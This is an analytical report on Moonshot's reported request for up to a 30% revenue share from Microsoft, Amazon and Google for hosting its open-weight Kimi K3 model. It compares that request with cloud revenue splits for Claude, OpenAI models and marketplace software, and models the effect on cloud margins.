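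Under a paid-support model, a developer gives away the weights and charges for help using them. According to TMTPost, DigitalOcean's chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, described its deal with Moonshot this way, with the basic model free and close cooperation, optimised deployment and early access to the next version as paid extras. These extras give a host a reason to sign even if it doubts the licence is enforceable. But the developer needs skilled staff to support each customer. Microsoft and Google also have plenty of engineers who can tune a model themselves, so early access would probably be worth more to them than technical help.

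### Could charging drive users away?

A cloud provider that dislikes Moonshot's terms can offer another model, and K3 had close competitors within a month of its launch. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as K3, and Qwen3.8-Max scored 58. A host with revenue between $20 million and $10 billion needs Moonshot's agreement to sell K3 but can sell GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai. The three big cloud providers would have to go through Z.ai's review to sell GLM-5.3, which they may not welcome, but the review has no published price.

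DeepSeek may be an even easier substitute. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores of 87.9 for an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and 88.3 for K3 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. K3 had a clearer lead on the coding test DeepSWE, with 67.5 to 62.7. If that version of DeepSeek has the MIT licence that TMTPost attributes to V4, a cloud company can offer most of K3's ability and keep all the revenue. Patience argues that open models don't have to win much of the market to limit what closed ones can charge. Similarly, a free model limits what Moonshot can charge for a slightly better one.

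More free models are also coming. Brand and Lambert note that Western developers were adopting open licences in 2026 as Moonshot and Alibaba were tightening theirs.

It is harder to show that restrictions have slowed adoption. noze found that by 2 September the MIT-licensed GLM-5.3-Flash had 441,348 downloads, almost five times as many as GLM-5.3. But Flash has less than half as many parameters and is far easier to run, and hardly anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 has $10 billion in revenue. A later count on Z.ai's page showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, so many people were downloading it despite its custom licence. Qwen3.8-27B, an Apache-licensed model small enough for a laptop, collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, but its size may explain that as well as its licence.

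Usage data are a better guide than downloads, because the restrictions fall on companies that sell tokens. Zhang reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in early August, at 7.22 trillion tokens in a week. Moonshot also had a model in the top ten. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reported that in August open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens passing through Vercel's AI Gateway, another service that connects developers to models. The average price per token fell by 23.2%. Overall demand for open-weight models was still growing after K3's licence appeared, but these totals can't show whether customers were avoiding the restricted ones.

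DigitalOcean signed with Moonshot when GLM-5.2 was already available under the MIT licence. This is some evidence in Moonshot's favour, because at least one host thought K3 and the help that came with it were worth a contract. GLM-5.3's weights came out on 25 August, the day before Reuters reported the talks with the three clouds, so the clouds had a stronger alternative than DigitalOcean did.

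## How had the three clouds hosted open-weight models, including Kimi?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all sold earlier Kimi models as their own managed services, under licences that did not require them to pay Moonshot. By contrast, in August 2026 Azure customers could buy K3 through a partner company, Fireworks AI, while Amazon and Google had published instructions for running it on rented machines. Two Chinese news outlets reported in September that Amazon had begun selling K3 itself and sharing the revenue. In November Microsoft added K3.1 Pro to its catalogue, apparently running it on its own machines.

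### Three ways to offer the same model

Whether a cloud needs Moonshot's agreement depends mostly on who runs the model. The table applies the K3 licence to the three usual arrangements.

| | Managed hosting | Partner-run listing | Self-deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The cloud | The partner | The customer, on machines rented from the cloud |
| Who bills the customer | The cloud, by the token | The cloud, by the token or for reserved capacity | The cloud, for machine time |
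| Who handles prompts and replies | The cloud | The cloud and the partner | The customer |
| Who needs Moonshot's agreement | The cloud | The partner, and probably not the cloud | The customer, if its group sells model access, earns over $20 million a year and uses K3 for more than internal work |
| Who would owe Moonshot a share | The cloud | Probably the partner | Probably nobody, unless the customer resells access |

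The last row is an inference from the licence and the reported request, since no contract is public. It would change if "K3-related services" included machine rental.

The August talks were about managed hosting. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which summarises the Reuters report, describes agreements that would let the three companies host K3. Business customers often prefer this arrangement because they deal with only one company. In a post about the MiniMax models on Bedrock, AWS promises that inference runs entirely on infrastructure it operates and that it does not share customers' content with the model's developer.

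The cloud still bills the customer for a partner-run listing, so the customer may not notice that another company did the computing. Self-deployment gives the customer the most control, but the customer has to pay for the machines even when nobody is using the model.

### The earlier models on Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure

Amazon had been adding Chinese open-weight models to Bedrock for more than a year before K3. According to AWS's *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock*, in March 2025 AWS became the first cloud to offer DeepSeek-R1 as a fully managed, "serverless" model, which customers could use without reserving a machine. SiliconANGLE's *AWS adds fully managed AI models* (2025) reported that AWS added DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that September.

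The biggest batch came on 2 December 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) lists Kimi K2 Thinking alongside models from MiniMax, Mistral, NVIDIA and Alibaba's Qwen team. It also lists three Gemma models from Google and two models from OpenAI, so Amazon was willing to host open models from direct competitors.

Six more followed on 10 February 2026, all from Chinese developers. They included Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) says Project Mantle, Amazon's new software for serving models, made it easier to add them. By then, hosting another Chinese model seems to have been fairly routine for Amazon.

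Amazon and Moonshot also had a wider business relationship. IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026), roughly "Moonshot's Kimi expands its global business with AWS", appeared on 10 July, six days before Moonshot announced K3. It reported that Moonshot had joined AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for other companies' software, and that the two companies planned joint products for finance, healthcare and manufacturing. Amazon was also still adding newer Kimi models to Bedrock. The article reads like promotional material and mentions no payment from Amazon to Moonshot.

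Google was the first of the three to offer K2 Thinking. Google Cloud's *Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the managed version's release date as 13 November 2025, 19 days before Amazon's. Customers could also deploy their own copy from Model Garden, Google's model catalogue. Both were then part of Vertex AI, which Google replaced in 2026 with the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, as Hodge reported in the trade publication Reworked. Coverage of the K3 talks that mentions "Vertex AI" is using the service's old name.

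Google has continued to host Chinese models. In October 2026 it added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a fully managed model in public preview, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. If Google was holding back from K3 at that point, it was not because it refused to host Chinese models in general.

Microsoft followed Moonshot's releases most closely. It announced K2 Thinking as a "direct from Azure" model on 8 December 2025 (Savage, 2025). According to Microsoft's *Kimi-K2.5*, the company manages such models itself and sells them under a single licence with no third-party dependencies. It later gave the same status to K2.6 and K2.7 Code, in versions dated April and June 2026 (Microsoft, *Kimi-K2.6*; Microsoft, *Kimi-K2.7-Code*).

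At the start of September, five weeks after Moonshot released K3's weights, Microsoft's list of models hosted on Azure included prices for K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code, but not for K3. The new requirement to sign an agreement with Moonshot probably explains K3's absence, although the model's size may have contributed. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2.6, so Microsoft would have had to set aside far more hardware for it.

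### Had clouds paid for open weights before?

Amazon, Microsoft or Google could have paid Moonshot for engineering help or early access, although the K2 licence did not require it. None of them has disclosed such a payment. The same is true of payments to DeepSeek for its MIT-licensed R1 model.

Meta is the best-known precedent for payment. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued the company over the training of its Llama models. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta had downloaded datasets of books from "shadow libraries", which distribute books for free regardless of copyright. A passage about Llama's income in one of the plaintiffs' filings became public on 19 March 2025.

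According to the passage, Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" that companies earn by hosting Llama. *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025) contrasted this with a July 2024 blog post in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "selling access" to Llama was not Meta's business model. Both statements can be true if the income was small compared with Meta's advertising business, but Meta was still earning something from weights it gave away.

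It is unclear whether any of the three big clouds paid Meta. The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* noted that the filing does not name the hosts that paid. Meta's public list of Llama partners included Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, but also Nvidia, Databricks, Groq, Dell and Snowflake. The percentage that hosts paid is not public either.

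The authors' lawyers had a reason to stress Meta's income, because commercial use can weigh against a fair use defence. But the passage probably drew on Meta's confidential business information, since it was missing from the earlier public version of the filing. That makes it more credible than an ordinary allegation by an opponent.

Meta had signed agreements to charge hosts for Llama, a model anyone can download, before Moonshot made its request. The companies at the August talks may have signed such agreements themselves. But no rate or payer is named, so the agreements don't show whether 30% was high or low.

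### Kimi K3 on Azure through Fireworks

Azure customers could buy access to K3 almost a month before Reuters reported the talks. On 30 July, three days after Moonshot released the weights, TechNode reported that K3 was available through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry, the part of Azure that sells AI models. Foundry handled purchasing, identity checks, billing and governance, and Fireworks ran the model.

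Fireworks is an American company that specialises in running open-weight models quickly. Microsoft announced their partnership as a public preview, starting with DeepSeek V3.2, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. Only the MiniMax model was new to Foundry, so at first Fireworks mainly gave customers a faster way to run models that Microsoft already offered. K2.6 was later available both directly from Microsoft and through Fireworks (as *FW-Kimi-K2.6*), but Microsoft offered K3 only through Fireworks.

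Under this arrangement, the charges appear on the customer's Azure bill and count towards any amount it has promised to spend with Microsoft, according to Fireworks AI's *Frontier open and custom models, inside Azure*. A company with money left in its commitment could try K3 without negotiating a new contract or finding a new budget.

But under the terms in Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3*, customer data "will be sent outside of Microsoft systems" and Foundry's usual commitments on where it processes data do not apply. The terms also call Fireworks on Foundry "a Non-Microsoft Product", while Fireworks AI describes the same service as "first-party" and assures buyers that they don't have to approve another vendor. A customer deciding whether it may send confidential records to K3 should rely on Microsoft's wording, because those terms come with the purchase.

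Fireworks AI also promises not to store prompts by default, holding them in temporary memory only while it answers the request. Its pay-by-the-token service runs in six US regions, and Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe does not cover it. A German bank that must keep its data in Europe could not use K3 this way, even if it was happy with Fireworks' security. Microsoft could offer such a bank more by hosting K3 itself, which gave it a reason to negotiate even though K3 was already in its catalogue.

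#### Do the licence's exemptions explain the listing?

Fireworks almost certainly needed an agreement with Moonshot. It sells access to models, and Microsoft said Fireworks was processing more than 13 trillion tokens a day when their partnership began. Even at an average of one cent per million tokens, far below what hosts charge for K3, that volume would bring in about $47 million a year, more than twice the licence's $20 million limit. No such agreement is public, but Fireworks would have taken a large risk by selling K3 on Microsoft's platform without one.

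Microsoft's position is less obvious. It passes K3 requests to Fireworks, which could count as relaying. For K3.1 Pro, Microsoft (2026) offers one connection that goes straight through to Fireworks, which looks like relaying, and another in which Foundry manages the session by keeping track of the conversation between requests, which is harder to describe that way. Customers may have had the same choice for K3.

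Despite the relay exclusion, the licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires Microsoft to have an agreement for any commercial use of K3, even relaying, because Microsoft sells access to many other models from its own machines.

The exemption for certified inference partners fits better because it has no limit on the size of the user. If Fireworks is certified, Microsoft can sell its K3 service without a separate agreement. The Azure listing does not identify Fireworks as certified, so this is only the most likely explanation.

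Microsoft could also argue that the licence doesn't bind it here. The licence applies to someone who obtains a copy of the model, and Microsoft may never have copied the weights, since the service it lists runs on Fireworks' machines. Either way, Moonshot would seek any share of the revenue from Fireworks, and Microsoft would keep whatever cut it had agreed with Fireworks.

### Running K3 on rented machines

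Amazon and Google both helped customers run K3 themselves. Smith, Zarum and Gangasani's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* (2026), a guide by three AWS employees, describes two methods. The simpler one uses SageMaker HyperPod, which installs the software, loads the model and checks that it works. The other uses Amazon's Kubernetes service and is for customers whose engineers prefer to manage the machines themselves.

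Both methods need a p6-b300 machine with eight NVIDIA B300 chips, which the customer has to reserve. On HyperPod, Amazon's software downloads the weights from Moonshot's page on Hugging Face and starts vLLM to run the model. The customer's programs can then send requests to a private address.

Google Cloud published a similar guide for the day the weights came out. Its Model Garden had a one-click template for setting up K3, and more experienced teams could follow detailed recipes instead. Google's setup used sixteen chips across two or four machines, depending on the type.

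Google Cloud tells customers to read K3's licence and make sure they comply with it before deploying the model. The AWS guide has no such warning. Most of its readers would not need one, because internal use is exempt. But a large software company that already sells access to models could follow the AWS instructions, build K3 into a commercial product and breach the licence without realising it.

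Amazon and Google probably don't need Moonshot's agreement to rent out machines in this way, unless they also supply the weights ready to run. In Amazon's HyperPod method and Google's detailed recipe, the weights come from Moonshot's download page, so the clouds seem to be renting out hardware rather than selling the model. Google's one-click template is less clear-cut, since Google does most of the setup. Moonshot doesn't seem to have objected, and Google thanks it in the guide for its "close collaboration and partnership".

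When customers deploy the model themselves, there is also no revenue from token sales to share. A follow-up AWS guide, *Deploying Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with vLLM*, presents the lack of per-token fees as an advantage, along with keeping data within the customer's own infrastructure. But few companies would use K3 enough to keep eight B300 chips busy, so self-deployment could not replace managed hosting for most of Amazon's customers.

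### K3 in the catalogues by December 2026

Amazon was reportedly the first of the three to sell K3 through its own service. On 21 September, TMTPost reported in *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* that Amazon had announced it was adding K3 to Bedrock, and that the rumoured revenue sharing between Moonshot and overseas clouds had formally begun. Yicai, a Shanghai financial news outlet, carried the same news 11 minutes later in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026). Both articles described payments to Moonshot based on customers' use of the model.

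These are the only known reports that one of the August negotiations ended in a deal. The two texts are so similar that they probably come from one briefing or press release, although Yicai credits its own reporter. Neither quotes Amazon or gives a percentage. TMTPost also called this the first time a Chinese developer had supplied the world's three biggest clouds under a revenue share, but Amazon was the only one of the three it named as carrying K3. Moonshot was still pursuing agreements with other overseas clouds.

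Both outlets mentioned a similar arrangement with Alibaba Cloud, and Alibaba Cloud's *kimi-k3* confirms that Alibaba runs the model itself. A large cloud may therefore have agreed to share K3 revenue before Amazon did. But Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, so it may have accepted terms that Amazon would not.

On 5 November, Microsoft (2026) announced that K3.1 Pro was coming to Foundry, at $2.30 per million input tokens and $11.50 per million output tokens. It listed Moonshot among the providers of Foundry's open-weight models and listed Fireworks separately, as a partner offering more models. This strongly suggests that Microsoft hosts K3.1 Pro itself, although Microsoft did not say in the announcement who owns the machines.

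Less than a week later, Microsoft added a Fireworks version of K3.1 Pro for $2.05 and $10.35, about 10% cheaper. Customers can now choose either version. Part of the price difference could be a payment to Moonshot, but Fireworks may well pay Moonshot too, and it may have lower costs.

If the K3.1 Pro licence still requires large hosts to sign an agreement, Microsoft's listing of the model is indirect evidence of a deal with Moonshot, because Microsoft would need one to host the model lawfully. K3 remains in Microsoft's catalogue as a Fireworks product.

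Google is not known to have added a managed version of either model. Its customers can still deploy K3 themselves from Model Garden. They pay Google for the machines, and Moonshot probably receives nothing.

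## How do the three clouds split revenue with developers of closed models?

When Amazon or Google sells access to a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, the developer usually gets most of the revenue and the cloud keeps a cut. That cut averaged about 16% on sales of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. Moonshot's request would leave the cloud with at least 70%, but the cloud would have to pay for running K3 out of that, so the two splits may be much closer after computing costs. Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI is different. OpenAI pays Microsoft part of its revenue, and Microsoft has reportedly paid OpenAI part of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models on Azure.

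### Does Moonshot's request reverse the usual arrangement?

The Next Web wrote that the clouds keep only a cut of the revenue from closed models, as they do when they sell most other companies' software. For that software, the seller sets the price and pays for the machines, while the cloud handles the billing and charges a fee. Microsoft and Google cut their standard marketplace fee from 20% to 3% in 2021. Amazon has charged 3% on most subscription software since January 2024, and less on large private contracts. A company that sells a $100 subscription this way gets about $97, from which it pays to run the software.

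Under Moonshot's proposal, the customer would still pay the cloud first. The proposal differs from the closed-model deals in how much revenue the cloud passes on and who pays for the computing.

Suppose a customer spends $100 on a model and the computing costs $40. If the cloud takes a 16% sales fee, the developer gets $84 and has $44 left after paying for the computing. Under the 30% maximum Moonshot requested, the developer gets $30 and the cloud gets $70. The cloud pays for the computing, so it has $30 left.

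In this example, the developer has more left with the sales fee only because computing costs less than $54. At $54, it would have $30 left either way, and at higher computing costs it would do better with Moonshot's terms.

The Next Web is therefore right that Moonshot would get the smaller share of the revenue, but a 30% payment to a company that runs none of the servers isn't comparable to an app store's 30% fee. Some hosts have already paid Meta for Llama, so Moonshot wouldn't be the first developer to be paid by a host.

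### What Anthropic pays the clouds

The best figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude directly and through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to list its shares on Nasdaq. Reuters had obtained a confidential draft of the prospectus a month earlier.

Amazon and Google handled about $2.16 billion of Claude sales in 2025, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue, according to the draft. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid them about $351 million for this, or 16 cents per dollar of sales. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (roughly "Anthropic's $2 trillion IPO exposes its weak spot"; 龙, 2026) gives both figures in its account of the Reuters report.

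The 16% is an average across Amazon and Google, which may charge different rates. It excludes Microsoft. No separate rate for Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry is public.

Anthropic's October filing attributes most of the rise in its sales, marketing and partnership costs in the first half of 2026 to "a $2.7 billion increase in fees paid to channel partners", as reported in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026). The total fees must have been between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion, because Anthropic spent only $120 million on sales, marketing and partnerships combined in the first half of 2025. The article's headline treats the increase as the total.

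Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). With revenue of $16.286 billion, that comes to about $7.8 billion. If all the channel fees went to the clouds, their cut would have been around 35%, more than double the 2025 rate.

But "channel partners" can also include consultancies and other resellers, so 35% is close to the upper limit of what the clouds charge. If the clouds still charged 16%, they would have received about $1.3 billion and other partners about $1.5 billion. Anthropic could also have agreed to higher rates, or sold more through whichever cloud charges most. The 2025 figure is better evidence of what a cloud charges because it covers only Amazon and Google, but Anthropic was much smaller that year.

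#### What Anthropic keeps after computing

Anthropic is responsible for pricing and delivering Claude even when a customer buys it from a cloud, so it also seems to pay for the computing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. After a 16% fee and computing at that average, Anthropic would have $29 left from a $100 sale, compared with the $30 Moonshot would get at its 30% maximum.

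The cloud's position would be similar too. It would collect a $16 fee and, if Anthropic did all the computing on that cloud, another $55 in rent. Under Moonshot's terms it would keep $70. Either way, it would pay for its own chips, buildings and electricity.

This comparison probably understates what Anthropic keeps from a sale. The 55% covers the whole company and almost certainly includes training new models, since the same costs were about twice its revenue a year earlier, so serving a customer must cost less than that. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, also reported that the ratio fell to 48% by the second quarter, which would leave $36 after a 16% fee. But if the clouds took 35%, Anthropic would have only $10 left at the half-year average. Moonshot would also have to pay for training out of its $30, so neither company's remainder is profit.

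### Why the same sale can count as $100 or $30 of revenue

Companies use two methods to record these sales. Under gross booking, a developer counts everything the customer paid as revenue and lists the cloud's cut as an expense. Under net booking, it counts only what it receives. On a $100 sale with a $16 fee, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $84, but the profit is the same.

The company that controls the service is what accountants call the principal, and it books the full price of a sale. Anthropic considers itself the principal for Claude because it sets the price and delivers the service, so it books the full price of cloud marketplace sales. If it had subtracted the $351 million in fees, its 2025 revenue would have been about $4.23 billion instead of $4.59 billion, or 8% lower.

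According to a June Reuters report that 龙 cites, OpenAI told investors and staff that this method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it was following established accounting rules. OpenAI's claim was wrong for full-year 2025 revenue, because the fees that year were far below $1 billion. It is more plausible for Anthropic's "run-rate" revenue, which scales up a recent period's sales to a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) put this at $47 billion in late May. If 48% of it came through clouds that charged 16%, the fees would be about $3.6 billion a year.

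OpenAI reports certain cloud sales net, counting only its own share as revenue, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. The difference between net and gross reporting can be much bigger than 16%. When Microsoft sells an OpenAI model on Azure for $100 and passes on $20, OpenAI reports $20 in revenue, while Anthropic reports the full $100 from a $100 sale of Claude on Bedrock.

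Moonshot would probably be in OpenAI's position. A cloud that ran K3 and set the price would have a good case for being the principal, so it would book the full $100 a customer spent and Moonshot would book at most $30. K3's cloud sales would look small in Moonshot's accounts next to a rival's gross figures, but Moonshot would spend almost none of that revenue on serving customers. Investors in its planned Hong Kong listing would have to allow for this when comparing it with Anthropic.

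### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, and money has moved in both directions. Press reports have long said that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. That revenue includes ChatGPT subscriptions, which customers buy directly from OpenAI, so the payment works more like a return on Microsoft's investment than a fee for finding customers.

Microsoft confirms in its accounts that OpenAI shares revenue with it but doesn't give the percentage. It booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to its annual filing (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). That total combines the revenue share with OpenAI's other business with Microsoft. In the next three months Microsoft took in another $10 billion from OpenAI, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue (24matins, 2026, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft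 en seulement trois mois*).

OpenAI probably paid Microsoft several times as much for computing in 2025 as it did in revenue share. OpenAI's leaked accounts for that year, which the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified, show $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, as capefearadvisors pointed out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is about $17 billion, whereas 20% of OpenAI's revenue would be $2.6 billion.

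#### What Microsoft paid OpenAI

Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models on Azure and reportedly paid OpenAI about 20% of that revenue. This is the closest known precedent for Moonshot's request, because Microsoft ran the models, billed the customers and paid the developer a minority share. On a $100 sale, OpenAI would have received about $20 and had no computing costs, while Moonshot would receive at most $30.

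Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in 2026. Malik (2026) reported in July, in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, that Microsoft had given up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. Microsoft also reportedly stopped paying OpenAI under the new terms. OpenAI was to keep paying Microsoft the same percentage until 2030, with a cap on the total.

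If those reports are right, Microsoft can now sell OpenAI's models on Azure and keep all the revenue. This would make 30% for K3 look expensive, but in return OpenAI became free to sell its models through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft had also invested in OpenAI for years, and the next company to host OpenAI's models could not expect the same terms.

About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the cost of delivering its products, went to Microsoft in 2025, but capefearadvisors does not give the total, so the amount OpenAI keeps from its own sales after serving costs can't be calculated. OpenAI's overall operating loss that year was $20.92 billion.

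### The known terms side by side

Mistral, Cohere and xAI have also sold closed models through one or more of the three clouds. None of them has a publicly known revenue split with a cloud, so they don't appear in the table.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model or software | Who sets the price | Who pays whom | Percentage | Revenue it applies to | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
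| Claude through Amazon and Google, 2025 | The cloud supplies the machines; Anthropic is responsible for the service | Anthropic | Anthropic pays the cloud | About 16% | Claude sales through the two clouds | Reuters calculation from a draft filing |
| Claude through cloud marketplaces, first half of 2026 | Varies by cloud | Anthropic | Anthropic pays the cloud | Unknown; around 35% at most | Claude sales through cloud marketplaces | Calculation from the October filing |
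| OpenAI's own products | OpenAI, largely on rented machines | OpenAI | OpenAI pays Microsoft | 20%, with a cap on the total | OpenAI's revenue | Press reports; Microsoft's filing confirms payments but not the rate |
| OpenAI models on Azure, before the 2026 revision | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft paid OpenAI | About 20% | Microsoft's sales of the models | Press reports |
| OpenAI models on Azure, after the revision | Microsoft | Microsoft | No revenue share to OpenAI | 0% | Microsoft's sales of the models | Press reports |
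| Ordinary subscription software in a cloud marketplace | The seller | The seller | The seller pays the cloud | About 3% | Sales through the marketplace | The clouds' standard fees |
| Kimi K3, as requested | The cloud | Not settled; probably the cloud | The cloud would pay Moonshot | Up to 30% | "K3-related services" | Reuters, citing unnamed sources |

The cloud's 16% cut on Claude is much higher than the 3% on ordinary software, probably because the cloud builds the model into its own AI service and has its sales staff offer it to existing customers. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that no single organisation could easily copy the three clouds' reach.

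### What the percentages leave out

A cloud can afford to charge a low fee if it makes money from the developer in other ways. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and rent computing capacity to it, and the shares and rent are worth far more to them than the fees.

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes. In one quarter of that year, Amazon booked more income from this investment than it earned from advertising, as Rijo noted. Most of that income comes from a rise in the stake's value, and each extra Claude sale on Bedrock may help raise it further. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* (2026) put Amazon's stake after Anthropic's IPO at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. El Folio's *Anthropic* (2026) put their combined stake at 28%.

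Some of the financing depends directly on cloud use. Zinner found that Amazon had promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reached targets for computing capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion in older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When these fall due, Amazon can deduct them from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. A percentage of Claude sales would not reflect the value of either arrangement.

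Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft on cloud services, according to its amended filing (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the clouds deliver that capacity.

The Amazon commitment averages $11 billion a year over ten years, about 31 times what Amazon and Google together earned in fees on Claude sales in 2025. Amazon has to supply computing in return, so the $11 billion is not profit, but even a modest margin on it would exceed those fees. OpenAI has made a similar promise to Microsoft and plans to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

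These commitments are part of what the developer pays for its place on the cloud. Unlike a sales fee, they put the developer at risk when sales are low. If nobody buys Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic owes no fee but still owes Amazon the minimum. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warned that the commitments could squeeze Anthropic's margins if demand slowed, because its customers are free to leave.

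Anthropic's draft prospectus warned that the clouds, which compete with it as well as sell its models, could see its prices and commercial terms, and that this might affect how much computing they gave it or how hard they promoted its models. Moonshot would have a similar problem with a cloud that sold K3 next to its own models, and would also depend on that cloud to set K3's price.

Exclusive rights to a model are also worth money to a cloud. While Microsoft had exclusive rights, a customer who wanted OpenAI's models from a large cloud had to use Azure, and might then buy storage and databases there too. A cloud can't get this advantage from K3, because other hosts already sell it and anyone with enough machines can run it. Anthropic's models are available on all three clouds, but customers can't download them and run them elsewhere.

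Reports of Moonshot's request don't mention the clouds getting shares in the company, a promise from it to buy computing, or exclusive rights. If the terms included none of these, a cloud would have to make its money from the 70% or more of K3 revenue that it kept.

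## What would a 30% share cost a cloud, and how would it be counted?

A 30% share would take $1,980 out of a $6,600 K3 bill and raise a cloud's break-even price by 43%. The cost depends on what the contract counts as revenue. If Moonshot's share applied to list prices, a 25% customer discount would raise it to 40% of what the cloud received. Moonshot could check the cloud's usage records without seeing any customer's prompts.

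### What customers pay for K3

In late October, Moonshot itself still charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to its product site, Kimi (2026). The input price falls to $0.30 per million for cached tokens, which the model has already processed in an earlier request and can reuse.

Amazon Bedrock charges 10% more, at $3.30 and $16.50, according to the price-comparison site cloudprice.net. AWS's price list, *Amazon Bedrock*, puts the Priority tier for Kimi models, which gives the fastest replies, at 75% above the standard price. The Flex tier, for work that can wait, is half the standard price. cloudprice.net's figures for K3 follow the same pattern, so the standard K3 price it gives is probably right.

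The price on Azure is less certain. The AI Wire, a site that uses AI to draft its summaries, took prices of $3.30 and $16.50 from a Microsoft post in July, while cloudprice.net lists $3 and $15. Microsoft's own catalogue page for K3 gives no price. Both pairs of prices could be correct if Microsoft charges more for keeping requests within a chosen region.

A company that uses K3 on Bedrock to review legal contracts might send a billion input tokens in a month and get back 200 million output tokens. The input and output would each cost $3,300, for a total of $6,600. A 30% share would give Moonshot $1,980 and leave Amazon $4,620 for computing and everything else. If the company went directly to Moonshot, it would pay $6,000, and Moonshot would keep all of it but have to run the model.

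### The effect on the cloud's margin

Let *p* be the price a cloud charges for some amount of K3 use, *c* the cost of serving it, and *s* the share of revenue that goes to Moonshot. The cloud's margin is then:

*p*(1 − *s*) − *c*

The cloud breaks even when this equals zero, at a price of *c*/(1 − *s*). A 30% share therefore raises the break-even price from *c* to *c*/0.7, or about 1.43*c*. The increase is more than 30% because Moonshot also takes 30% of whatever the cloud adds to the price. A 20% share would raise the break-even price by 25%, and a 10% share by 11%.

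How much this hurts depends on what the cloud already spends on serving the model.

| Serving cost per $100 of sales | Margin with no share | Margin with a 30% share | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $80 | $50 | 38% |
| $40 | $60 | $30 | 50% |
| $60 | $40 | $10 | 75% |
| $70 | $30 | $0 | 100% |
| $80 | $20 | −$10 | Profit becomes a loss |

To recover the payment from its customers and keep the same margin in dollars, Amazon would have to raise its prices by 43%, to about $4.71 and $23.57. But customers can buy K3 from Moonshot for $3 and $15, and cloudprice.net lists a smaller host, Sail, at $2.50 and $12.50. Some companies would pay extra to stay with a cloud they already use, though probably not that much. A cloud would therefore have to absorb most of the payment.

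A cloud that matched Moonshot's price and paid it a 30% share would keep $2.10 per million input tokens and $10.50 per million output tokens. To make a profit, it would have to keep the cost of serving K3 below 70% of Moonshot's price.

### What it costs to run K3

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, it uses only 16 of its 896 groups of parameters, called experts, plus the parameters that it uses for every token. Together, these make up 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. This greatly reduces the computation per token but not the memory K3 needs, because the next token may require different experts.

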